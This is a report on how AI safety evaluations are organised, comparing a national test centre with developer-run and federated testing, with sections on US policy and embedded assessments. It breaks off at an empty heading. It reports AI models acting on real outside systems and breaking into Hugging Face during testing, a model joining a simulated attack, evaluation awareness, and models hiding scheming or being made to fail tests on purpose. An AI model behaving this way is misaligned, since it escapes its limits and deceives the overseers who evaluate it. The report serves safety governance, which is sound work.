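# Centralized and federated testing infrastructure for AI safety evaluations

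## What it takes to test an AI model, and who can hold each part

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, to judge the model's risks. Some evaluations test for abilities that people could misuse to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Others test for unsafe behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and with what protections.

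*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what a test requires: computing power, access to the model, test data, software for running and scoring, and the funding and agreements that keep all of this available. Together with isolated computers and skilled staff, these make up the testing infrastructure. The parts that would lose their value or do harm if they leaked, such as answer keys and hazardous chemistry, are the evaluation assets.

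People disagree about who should hold all this. In centralized testing, one body holds the test material and runs the tests for all developers. In distributed testing, several organisations, including developers, run tests at their own sites. Federated testing is distributed testing in which the testers also follow common rules or tools and share their results.

### The testers

The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their own testing teams. The two government testing bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its American counterpart in the Department of Commerce. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards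 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Third-party evaluators are neither developers nor government bodies. METR, an American non-profit, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Irregular, a private security company, tests models' hacking skills.

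### One test from start to finish

"The Last Ones" is a UK AISI test of whether a model can break into a company's network. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

A test like this starts with a theory of harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes mapping how an ability could lead to real damage, then writing tasks to match. This often requires sensitive information about real attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that its members may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified areas.

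The Last Ones is a hacking test in which the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones, and the model must scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. The answer key is fairly simple, since the model either reaches a milestone or doesn't. Many other hacking tests, known as capture the flag, have an even simpler key because the model only has to find one hidden string, the "flag". Answer keys for chemistry tests are harder to make, because experts must write open-ended questions that have a clear right answer, plus a guide for grading them.

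One organization can write test tasks for another to use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a test from the company Scale that should help government agencies judge chemistry risks. A shared platform can also hold test data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US standards agency NIST will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

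The next part is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions inside the test. The Last Ones runs on virtual machines, and the model gets Kali Linux, a standard kit of hacking software. Testers must judge how tightly to seal the sandbox. In a range test in July 2026, UK AISI left internet access on so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Irregular meant to seal its own environment that summer but misconfigured it. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that its models acted on real outside systems in both cases. The outside testers, rather than OpenAI, ran both environments.

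Now the tester needs the model. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough computing power can run it. For every other model the developer decides who gets access, and in what form. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the forms into three levels:

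- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs. It can still vary a lot. A generous developer may add early versions from training, the model's written reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data.
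- White-box access opens up the model's internal activity in full, along with the signals that drive its training, and lets the tester change both.

Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives an outsider more to leak. For a hacking test, the most important question is often whether the safeguards are on. Developers put automatic filters, called classifiers, around a model to block suspicious requests, and a tester who leaves them on may measure the filters rather than the model's abilities. UK AISI ran its July test with the cyber classifiers off.

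Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some testers get access earlier in a model's development. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates, according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

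The developer wants to protect the model, and the tester wants to protect a held-out test, whose questions and answers developers never see. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat these two needs as one problem, because running the test puts both the model and the test on somebody's computers.

Once testers have access to the model, they try to draw out everything it can do, which is called elicitation. Elicitation can change the result enormously, since a model may fail at first only because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time. UK AISI's methods include rewriting prompts, training the model further, bypassing its safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. To avoid overstating the model's abilities, the institute tunes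 its methods on one set of tasks and tests on another.

Computing time alone makes a large difference to test results. UK AISI compared seven models on The Last Ones and on a smaller range that simulates an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On a subset of UK AISI's private hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with an increased budget. Whether a model can break into a network therefore depends on the budget, so whoever pays for the computing influences the score. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* makes much the same point about the "harness", its word for the setup around the model.

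Scoring The Last Ones mostly involves counting the milestones a model reaches in each of five independent runs. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Open-ended answers require more judgement. UK AISI has a language model grade them against experts' guides, and calibrates that grader with scores from human experts.

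Someone then has to interpret the score. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI in which Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete such an attack under the test conditions. But the simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators gave the model its initial access, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended company.

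UK AISI does not draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Its tiered approach, which it calls a work in progress, starts with quick automated tests that take days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual work and, if concern remains, several weeks of expert probing and perhaps trials with human volunteers. An outsider can also interpret results without running a separate test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a third-party evaluator, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests and how well they capture behaviour such as deception.

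The last step is publication, which the tester may not control either. Developers often report outside findings in a system card, the document they issue with a new model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it does so "where possible and relevant". Government testers can publish their own findings, but they don't always do so. CAISSI, whose independence from the White House is in dispute, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

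Laid out against the bodies that could do each job, the steps look roughly like this.

| Step | Developer | Government centre | Third-party evaluator | Shared platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tasks and keys | Yes, but may lack classified knowledge | Yes: The Last Ones | Yes: Irregular's private tasks | Yes: NIST's exclusive data |
| Build the sandbox | Yes, on its own servers | Yes: UK AISI's ranges | Yes: Irregular's environment | Could supply common software or hosted machines |
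| Supply the model | Yes; sole source if the weights are closed | Only if the weights are public | Only if the weights are public | Only if the weights are public |
| Elicit ability | Yes, with the fullest access | Yes, within the access it gets | Yes, within the access it gets | Could set standard budgets and setups |
| Score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one scoring tool for all |
| Interpret | Yes, but judges its own product | Yes, with security information | Yes: Transluce's review | Could set common thresholds |
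| Publish | Yes, in system cards | Yes, if its government allows | Yes, within its contract | Could publish results side by side |

Only the step in the third row is close to a natural monopoly. Each of the other six could be centralized or federated, and the choice can differ from step to step.

### Designing a test and running it

In practice, the most important split is between designing a test and running it. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over design (who decides what to test, and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, money and model access). They traced both through three joint exercises by a ten-member international network of government AI institutes.

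In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published reports, however, the exercise's lead ran those tasks, and the scoring tools were also the lead's. Australia ran independent tests in both 2025 exercises, and the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Money alone doesn't seem to explain these differences, since Canada, like Kenya, ran no models in any of the exercises, as far as the documents show. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether either country chose its role.

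One testing exercise can have many designers but run the models in very few places. A central body could also write one secret test and send it to a dozen approved laboratories, which would combine central design with distributed running. If the laboratories also followed common rules and pooled their results, the testing would be federated. The joint test of Kimi K3, in which two governments used one range, was a small step in that direction. By contrast, when OpenAI and METR each test the same model with their own methods, the testing is only distributed.

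### How things stand

Developers almost certainly do most of the testing. Outside testing is voluntary and few developers take part, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* presents it as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of outside evaluators' situation, and describes the field as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, usually the same access as any paying customer, though a few projects with government institutes had deeper access. Testers worked under one-off confidential contracts and depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They tended to test a model once, although companies kept updating their systems afterwards.

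Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version just before release is too late, since the model can do damage inside the company months earlier. In September 2026, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations for its pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study models during training, testing and internal use, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

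That is far more than black-box access, but critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say it falls well short of the promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The arrangement covers only four organisations at one company, so the survey's description probably still applies to most outsiders.

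Proposals for better testing fall into three broad groups. One would have a single national centre hold the secret test material and run the tests for every developer. Another would leave testing with the developers and various outside evaluators, each using its own methods. The third would also keep many testers at many sites, but require them to use common tools, follow common rules and share results.

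The camps disagree on five points. The first is comparability, meaning whether two testers who examine the same model get the same result. The second is secrecy and gaming, which covers leaked test questions and anything a developer or model does to raise the model's score without making it safer or more capable in use. The third is security, or where hazardous test material and unreleased models are least likely to be stolen or cause an accident. The fourth is independence, or who can publish a result that a company or government would rather not see published. The fifth is cost and speed, which matter because developers release new models often and skilled testers are scarce.

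## The case for one national test centre

Supporters of a single national centre first argue that testing AI models for dangerous weapons knowledge requires state secrets. A test of whether a model could help design a nuclear bomb, for example, needs questions about bomb design and an answer key, and both are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* uses nuclear design as its example of a test so sensitive that foreign governments would try to steal it. Hacking tests are less sensitive, but a realistic test of an attack on a power grid still draws on what intelligence services know about the people who attempt such attacks, and they won't share that with a start-up. Developers seem to accept this argument. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents government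 expertise as necessary for the company to anticipate national security risks.

A single centre could also test every model on the same tasks, with the same computing budget and scoring. A difference between two results would then probably reflect a difference between the models. When developers each choose their own budget, their results are very hard to compare, given how much the budget alone changed scores on The Last Ones.

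Taxpayers fund a public centre, so it has no commercial stake in test results, although it is accountable to politicians. A developer loses revenue when a bad result delays a release. UK AISI says this kind of conflict of interest can also affect which risks a tester chooses to examine. A company can pass all its own tests by leaving out the ones it might fail. Third-party evaluators have a weaker form of the same conflict because they depend on developers' goodwill.

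Supporters also point out that very few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology or network intrusion. If these people were spread across a dozen organisations, every team might be too small. But a government may not be able to hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers most US government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

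Few people hold the purest version of this position, that one body should do all the testing, and AISI does not. It argues that the science benefits when many parties attempt rigorous evaluations, and it considers that science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. The existing centres therefore show what a state tester can do, but not how a sole tester would work.

### How the British institute works

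UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It described its early lessons before February 2025, so some details may have changed. At that time, it focused on models likely to match or beat the best ones available, and it could use training compute as a rough guide. It admitted that this approach could miss dangerous models.

Its tests covered four areas:

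- misuse, meaning chemical, biological and hacking abilities
- effects on society, such as a model's power to manipulate what people believe
- autonomy, or whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight
- safeguards, and how well they stand up to people trying to get round them

The institute chose these areas because the possible harm was large, government could contribute, and others were not already doing the work.

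AISI tests models before and after release. Ideally it would test more often, and it lists events that should prompt a new round of testing. One is a model overtaking the previous best while still in training. Two others happen after release, so a single test before launch would miss them. A developer may connect the model to a new tool, such as web search, or someone outside the company may invent software that gets more out of a model that has been on sale for months.

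The institute asks developers for the helpful-only version of a model as well as the one the public will get, a way to switch the safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further. It also asks for regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best, and for the developer's own test results so that it can calibrate its own. Even a state tester with security clearances depends heavily on the company it is testing. Tests may run on the developer's servers, so the institute seeks guarantees that the developer won't log them, because logs would leave the test questions in the company's records.

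Time before a launch is short, so the institute does as much as it can in advance. It designs the experiments, has research directors and outside advisers review them, and drafts the results report before the model arrives. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait, because testers must tune them to the model. AISI calls this advance work preregistration. It saves days and makes it harder for testers to choose which results matter after they have seen them. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it considers how close the resemblance must be an unsolved question.

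The slowest tests involve people. In expert red teaming, specialists attack the model by hand. They may follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Nobody can ethically run the full experiment for a biological attack, so the institute uses harmless tasks instead and must show that they are a fair substitute.

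The best evidence that a national test centre adds something is AISI's biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI reports that this work found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (methods of defeating a model's safeguards across many kinds of request). Both companies have capable safety teams of their own, so the fact that government testers still found vulnerabilities supports having a strong government tester. It is weaker support for having only one tester, since a good private team might have found the same vulnerabilities.

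### How the American centre works

The American centre also works through agreements with companies. It signed its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta.

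By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a purely private evaluator could not easily arrange.

Much of the secret knowledge comes from other agencies. The centre convenes a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that its members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, and that the taskforce itself evaluates the models. NIST, the centre's parent agency, is better placed to know, and it describes a looser arrangement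 in which evaluators from across government may join a test and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. If NIST is right, the American centre works partly by bringing together experts who remain employed by other agencies.

The centre's authority is also limited. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of risks to national security, including hacking, biological and chemical risks. The centre also studies foreign models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the strongest argument for a national centre rests on classified knowledge, and the centre does not have the lead on classified evaluations.

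US agencies disagreed in the spring of 2026 over who should run a national test centre. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over model testing. The NSA won responsibility for at least the hacking tests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its third section creates a testing process.

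1. Several agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST.
2. The agencies set a threshold on that benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
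3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. Government and developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only hacking, not biological weapons, chemical weapons or scheming, so the order falls well short of a national test centre for AI risk in general. The 30 days also end at the release to partners rather than the public launch, so the public may wait longer than a month.

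The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but how voluntary the process is remains disputed. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who points out that a developer can refuse access but has no say over the designation.

Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day window. His AI adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. A month is enough for one serious round of testing by UK AISI's standards, since its deepest tier takes several weeks, but it's probably too short to find a serious problem, wait for the developer to fix it and test again.

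Nobody outside seems to know what happens if the month runs out first. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reads the order as letting developers release a model over the government's objections, but notes that they would fear legal and financial backlash. They have some reason to fear it, since the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The title of Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, even calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

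The order left the details of steps three to five to a written framework, due by August 1. The White House said it met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and it had taken comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the public would not see the framework.

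People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the same day that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review, and they encouraged companies to hand over models as close to the release version as possible. The government would then test nearly the same model the public will get, but it would learn nothing about the months in which the developer's own staff had been using it, which is the period that worries Apollo Research.

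The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A practical reason is that the government can test these models without asking anyone. But no one can recall an open model after its release, so testing before release would be more valuable for open models than for any others.

Participation is hard to judge from outside. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). At the end of September six developers signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the American approach as still self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Conner, the White House had not published the framework as of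 October 13.

### Proposals that go further

The most forceful proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced that September. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part. On request, they would have to give the programme whatever it needed, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system, including by open-source release, without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

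However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part and handed over its weights could still release a model that got a terrible result. The programme would give the developer a formal report and tell Congress what it had learned. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight and address licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

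The TEST AI Act is much more modest. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes a pilot testbed, run with heavy involvement from the Energy Department's national laboratories, to develop and refine standards for measuring AI systems. The Act would not require anyone to have their systems tested against those standards.

The Federation of American Scientists has two plans for the Commerce Department. The first would enlarge the existing centre into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of national security officials. Most of the engineering in the plan is for a secure computing site. Some tests need a model's weights, and a centre that holds weights from several companies is a tempting target for thieves. The federation therefore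 proposes an "air-gapped" core, cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by hostile states. Less sensitive tests would run at the national laboratories.

The memo cites an estimate that the centre's core would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's large models in 2024. A state can therefore afford to test models that it could never afford to build. The memo acknowledges that security is the hard part. Without a sufficiently secure site, the centre could not host weights at acceptable risk, and its tests would suffer badly.

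The second plan tries to solve the pay problem with a National AI Laboratory that can recruit outside civil service rules. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for and an outside organisation runs, as Caltech does NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists also hopes to attract researchers who would accept less money in exchange for the freedom to publish, but that freedom is hard to reconcile with classified testing. The plan has two versions, a prototype with dozens of staff and a full laboratory, which it compares to a centre with about 700 staff. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to set up, and developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

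| Scheme | Who would run it | Must developers take part? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, Treasury and CISA | No, though they can't refuse the label | In force; framework unpublished in mid-October 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Yes, or pay at least $1 million a day | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; not law |
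| TEST AI Act | Department of Energy and NIST | No; it is a pilot for measurement standards | Appears to be still a bill |
| CAISI+ | Department of Commerce | Not at first; the White House would study whether it needs new powers | A proposal; CAISSI's published remit has no emergency role or secure site |
| National AI Laboratory | An outside operator under the Department of Commerce | No | A proposal; no sign that Commerce has adopted it |

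Only Hawley's bill would force a developer to hand anything over. The others either rely on voluntary cooperation or improve the tools, and a centre that tests only willing companies can't measure all companies by the same standard.

### Secret criteria

The most common objection is that outsiders can't check a secret test. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu writes that under the executive order, the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, and no outsider with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

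UK AISI's experiments suggest that if the NSA gave each model too small a computing budget, the benchmark would understate what the models can do, and dangerous ones would fall below the threshold. An outside researcher might spot this flaw in an afternoon if the method were published, but in a classified method it could go unnoticed until an attack.

There is also a complaint about fairness. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only big companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small company that can't see the rules has no way to plan for them. A coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

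One argument for keeping tests inside a national centre is that developers can train on whatever the government publishes. Developers may be tempted to make their models score too low, and one that knew the tasks could teach its model to fail or refuse those particular ones while leaving the underlying ability intact for anyone who asked in a different way. AISI raises the concern that somebody might manipulate models to fail specific tests, and it wants to give companies enough information to trust its results without revealing its full method. Publishing realistic hacking or weapons tasks would also make them available to attackers.

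That reply seems right for questions and answer keys, but it is weaker for the threshold. A developer who knew the exact cut-off score could aim just below it, but a description in words, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", would reveal very little. The reply hardly applies to the framework, which covers matters like confidentiality, storage and the choice of partners. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said only that the administration won't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

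Liu suggests a compromise in which outsiders with security clearances check the secret parts. Existing federally funded centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as third-party assessors, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Hawley's bill similarly includes classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible".

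These assessors would take no money from developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. However, the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, does pay them. They could probably catch a technical error such as the wrong computing budget, but it is less clear that they would oppose a designation the NSA was determined to make.

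## The case for testing by developers and many separate evaluators

A developer has its model months before any national centre could see it. It also has the weights, the training records and the engineers who built the model. These are good reasons to do most of the testing at the developer. A separate argument is that several organisations should test each model, wherever the testing happens. The two often go together in practice, but a developer could be the only tester of its own model, and a dozen outside organisations could test a model without entering the developer's offices.

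### Testing where the model is

The simplest advantage of testing at the developer is that the weights stay on servers the developer has to protect anyway. A national centre that held several companies' weights would need a highly secure site of its own. The developer's staff can also use white-box access, which outsiders rarely get, and they know how to get the model to perform at its best, which is presumably why UK AISI likes to consult them.

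Developers can also test much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's own safety testing. A centre that received the models a few weeks before launch would probably have been too late to prevent this.

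Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a more technical reason to look early. Testers can still catch a scheming model after training if it misjudges when it can safely misbehave, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. They miss it only if it avoids such mistakes and its reasoning is too opaque for those predictions, and training might make both true. Halfway through training, a model might write openly about tricking its grader, but by the end it might leave such thoughts out or phrase them innocently. Testers who see only the final version would then miss a problem they might have found in the checkpoints (versions saved during training).

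Developers could accidentally train a model to hide what it is thinking. When staff notice alarming reasoning during training, they may add examples of nicer-looking reasoning and carry on. Each fix can be sensible, but after enough of them, the result is hard to distinguish from deliberately training the model to hide its thinking.

Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude to tests changes a lot during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn compares an early and a late checkpoint from one long training run. The rate of evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it may be under test, rose from 2% to 20.6%. However, this trait became more visible during training, whereas Apollo is worried about one that becomes hidden. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this and says that nobody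 has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild.

Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, which evaluators could introduce gradually:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests saved versions of the model without seeing any training data. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and send back the results, or it can let the evaluator use the checkpoints directly. Direct use is better because the evaluator can follow up on surprises.
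- In a data inspection, the evaluator examines what went into training, such as example answers, practice tasks and the reward the model received for each attempt. This can reveal whether training actually rewarded scheming.
- In a process review, the developer shares a record of what staff saw go wrong during training and what they changed in response.

These assessments can run alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases. Checkpoint evaluations in particular seem to take few enough resources to be worth doing even if Apollo's worry is mistaken.

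Apollo does not want to leave this work to developers, though. It says developers already study their training runs, but mainly to fix problems that make the product worse. A model that hides its scheming well may cause no such problems, so a busy product team has little reason to look for scheming. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it intends to carry out these assessments itself, but its point about incentives seems right.

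### Why more than one tester

Different testers make different mistakes, so a second tester may catch what the first one missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward-seeking model at Anthropic called Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, but the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This example supports using varied tests, which one organisation could in principle run by itself. But separate organisations are a fairly reliable way to get variety, because each has its own ideas about what could go wrong.

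In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure.

A rival developer has the skill and computing power to run good tests and no reason to be lenient, but it may have a reason to be harsh. Developers would also be especially reluctant to give a rival unreleased weights or training data, so cross-tests suit finished products much better than models still in training.

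Extra testers help less if they all make the same mistakes. Ten evaluators with the same access as an ordinary customer will all miss the problems that access can't reveal. Apollo Research argues that outsiders need white-box access to deal with evaluation awareness, since a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Adding more evaluators with the usual black-box access would therefore probably achieve little.

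Another argument for several testers is that a sole tester would decide what counts as a risk, partly by what it left out. UK AISI chose four areas, and developers hardly cover more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Nine monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and none committed to a process for finding new kinds. An outside group can study a risk that is on neither the company's list nor the government's. For example, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whether people become addicted to AI.

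Finally, a sole tester can fail. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that government institutes may lose funding and become a "single point of failure". Politics can also disrupt testing. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, which would matter far more if nobody else were testing.

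### Dividing up the work

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest how to divide the work of writing tests. They consider four arrangements: a government institute writes a test alone, it writes one with hired experts, outside groups write tests with grants from governments or companies, or developers write their own. The memo is about who should write tests rather than who should run them, but the two jobs overlap because running a test or interpreting its results often requires knowing how it was built.

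The memo's criteria cover both the risk and the method of testing.

| Criterion | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Favours organisations with the right specialists, such as virologists |
| Secrecy of the information | Favours government if the test needs classified data |
| Urgency | Favours whoever can produce a test fastest if harm could come soon |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Favours a publicly accountable body if companies and third parties have other incentives |
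| Access to the model | Favours developers, or outsiders with deep access, if the test must be fitted to one model |
| Cost | Rules out organisations that can't pay for the experts, data and computing |
| Expertise in the method | Favours people who know how to prompt models or study their internals |
| Ease of checking | Makes it safer to rely on outsiders or developers if government can verify that the test works |

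The paper applies these criteria in two steps. It first considers which organisations could write a given test, which depends on factors such as expertise, security clearances, model access and money. It then considers which of them should write it, based on speed and independence. If the best-placed organisation has a conflict of interest, the paper considers whether a public body could detect a test that didn't work.

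They work through three examples. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They think government should write this test in-house because it may need classified information and very deep access to the model. The second measures how much a model helps volunteers with biological tasks using unclassified information. For this test, they think government should fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for the third example, a black-box test of hacking ability.

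Under this approach, a national centre runs the tests that involve classified weapons knowledge, where the case for centralizing is strongest, and developers and other evaluators run much of the rest. The memo cautions against overestimating the need for security clearances, even in biology. A test of how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work, for example, needs no secret information. The American government seems to take a different view of hacking, since Executive Order 14409 makes its hacking benchmark classified.

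The criteria have no weights, and the paper says its framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case. When a test is both urgent and commercially sensitive, a developer may be the fastest author but also the least independent, so two reasonable people could apply the same criteria and choose different authors.

### Outsiders inside the company

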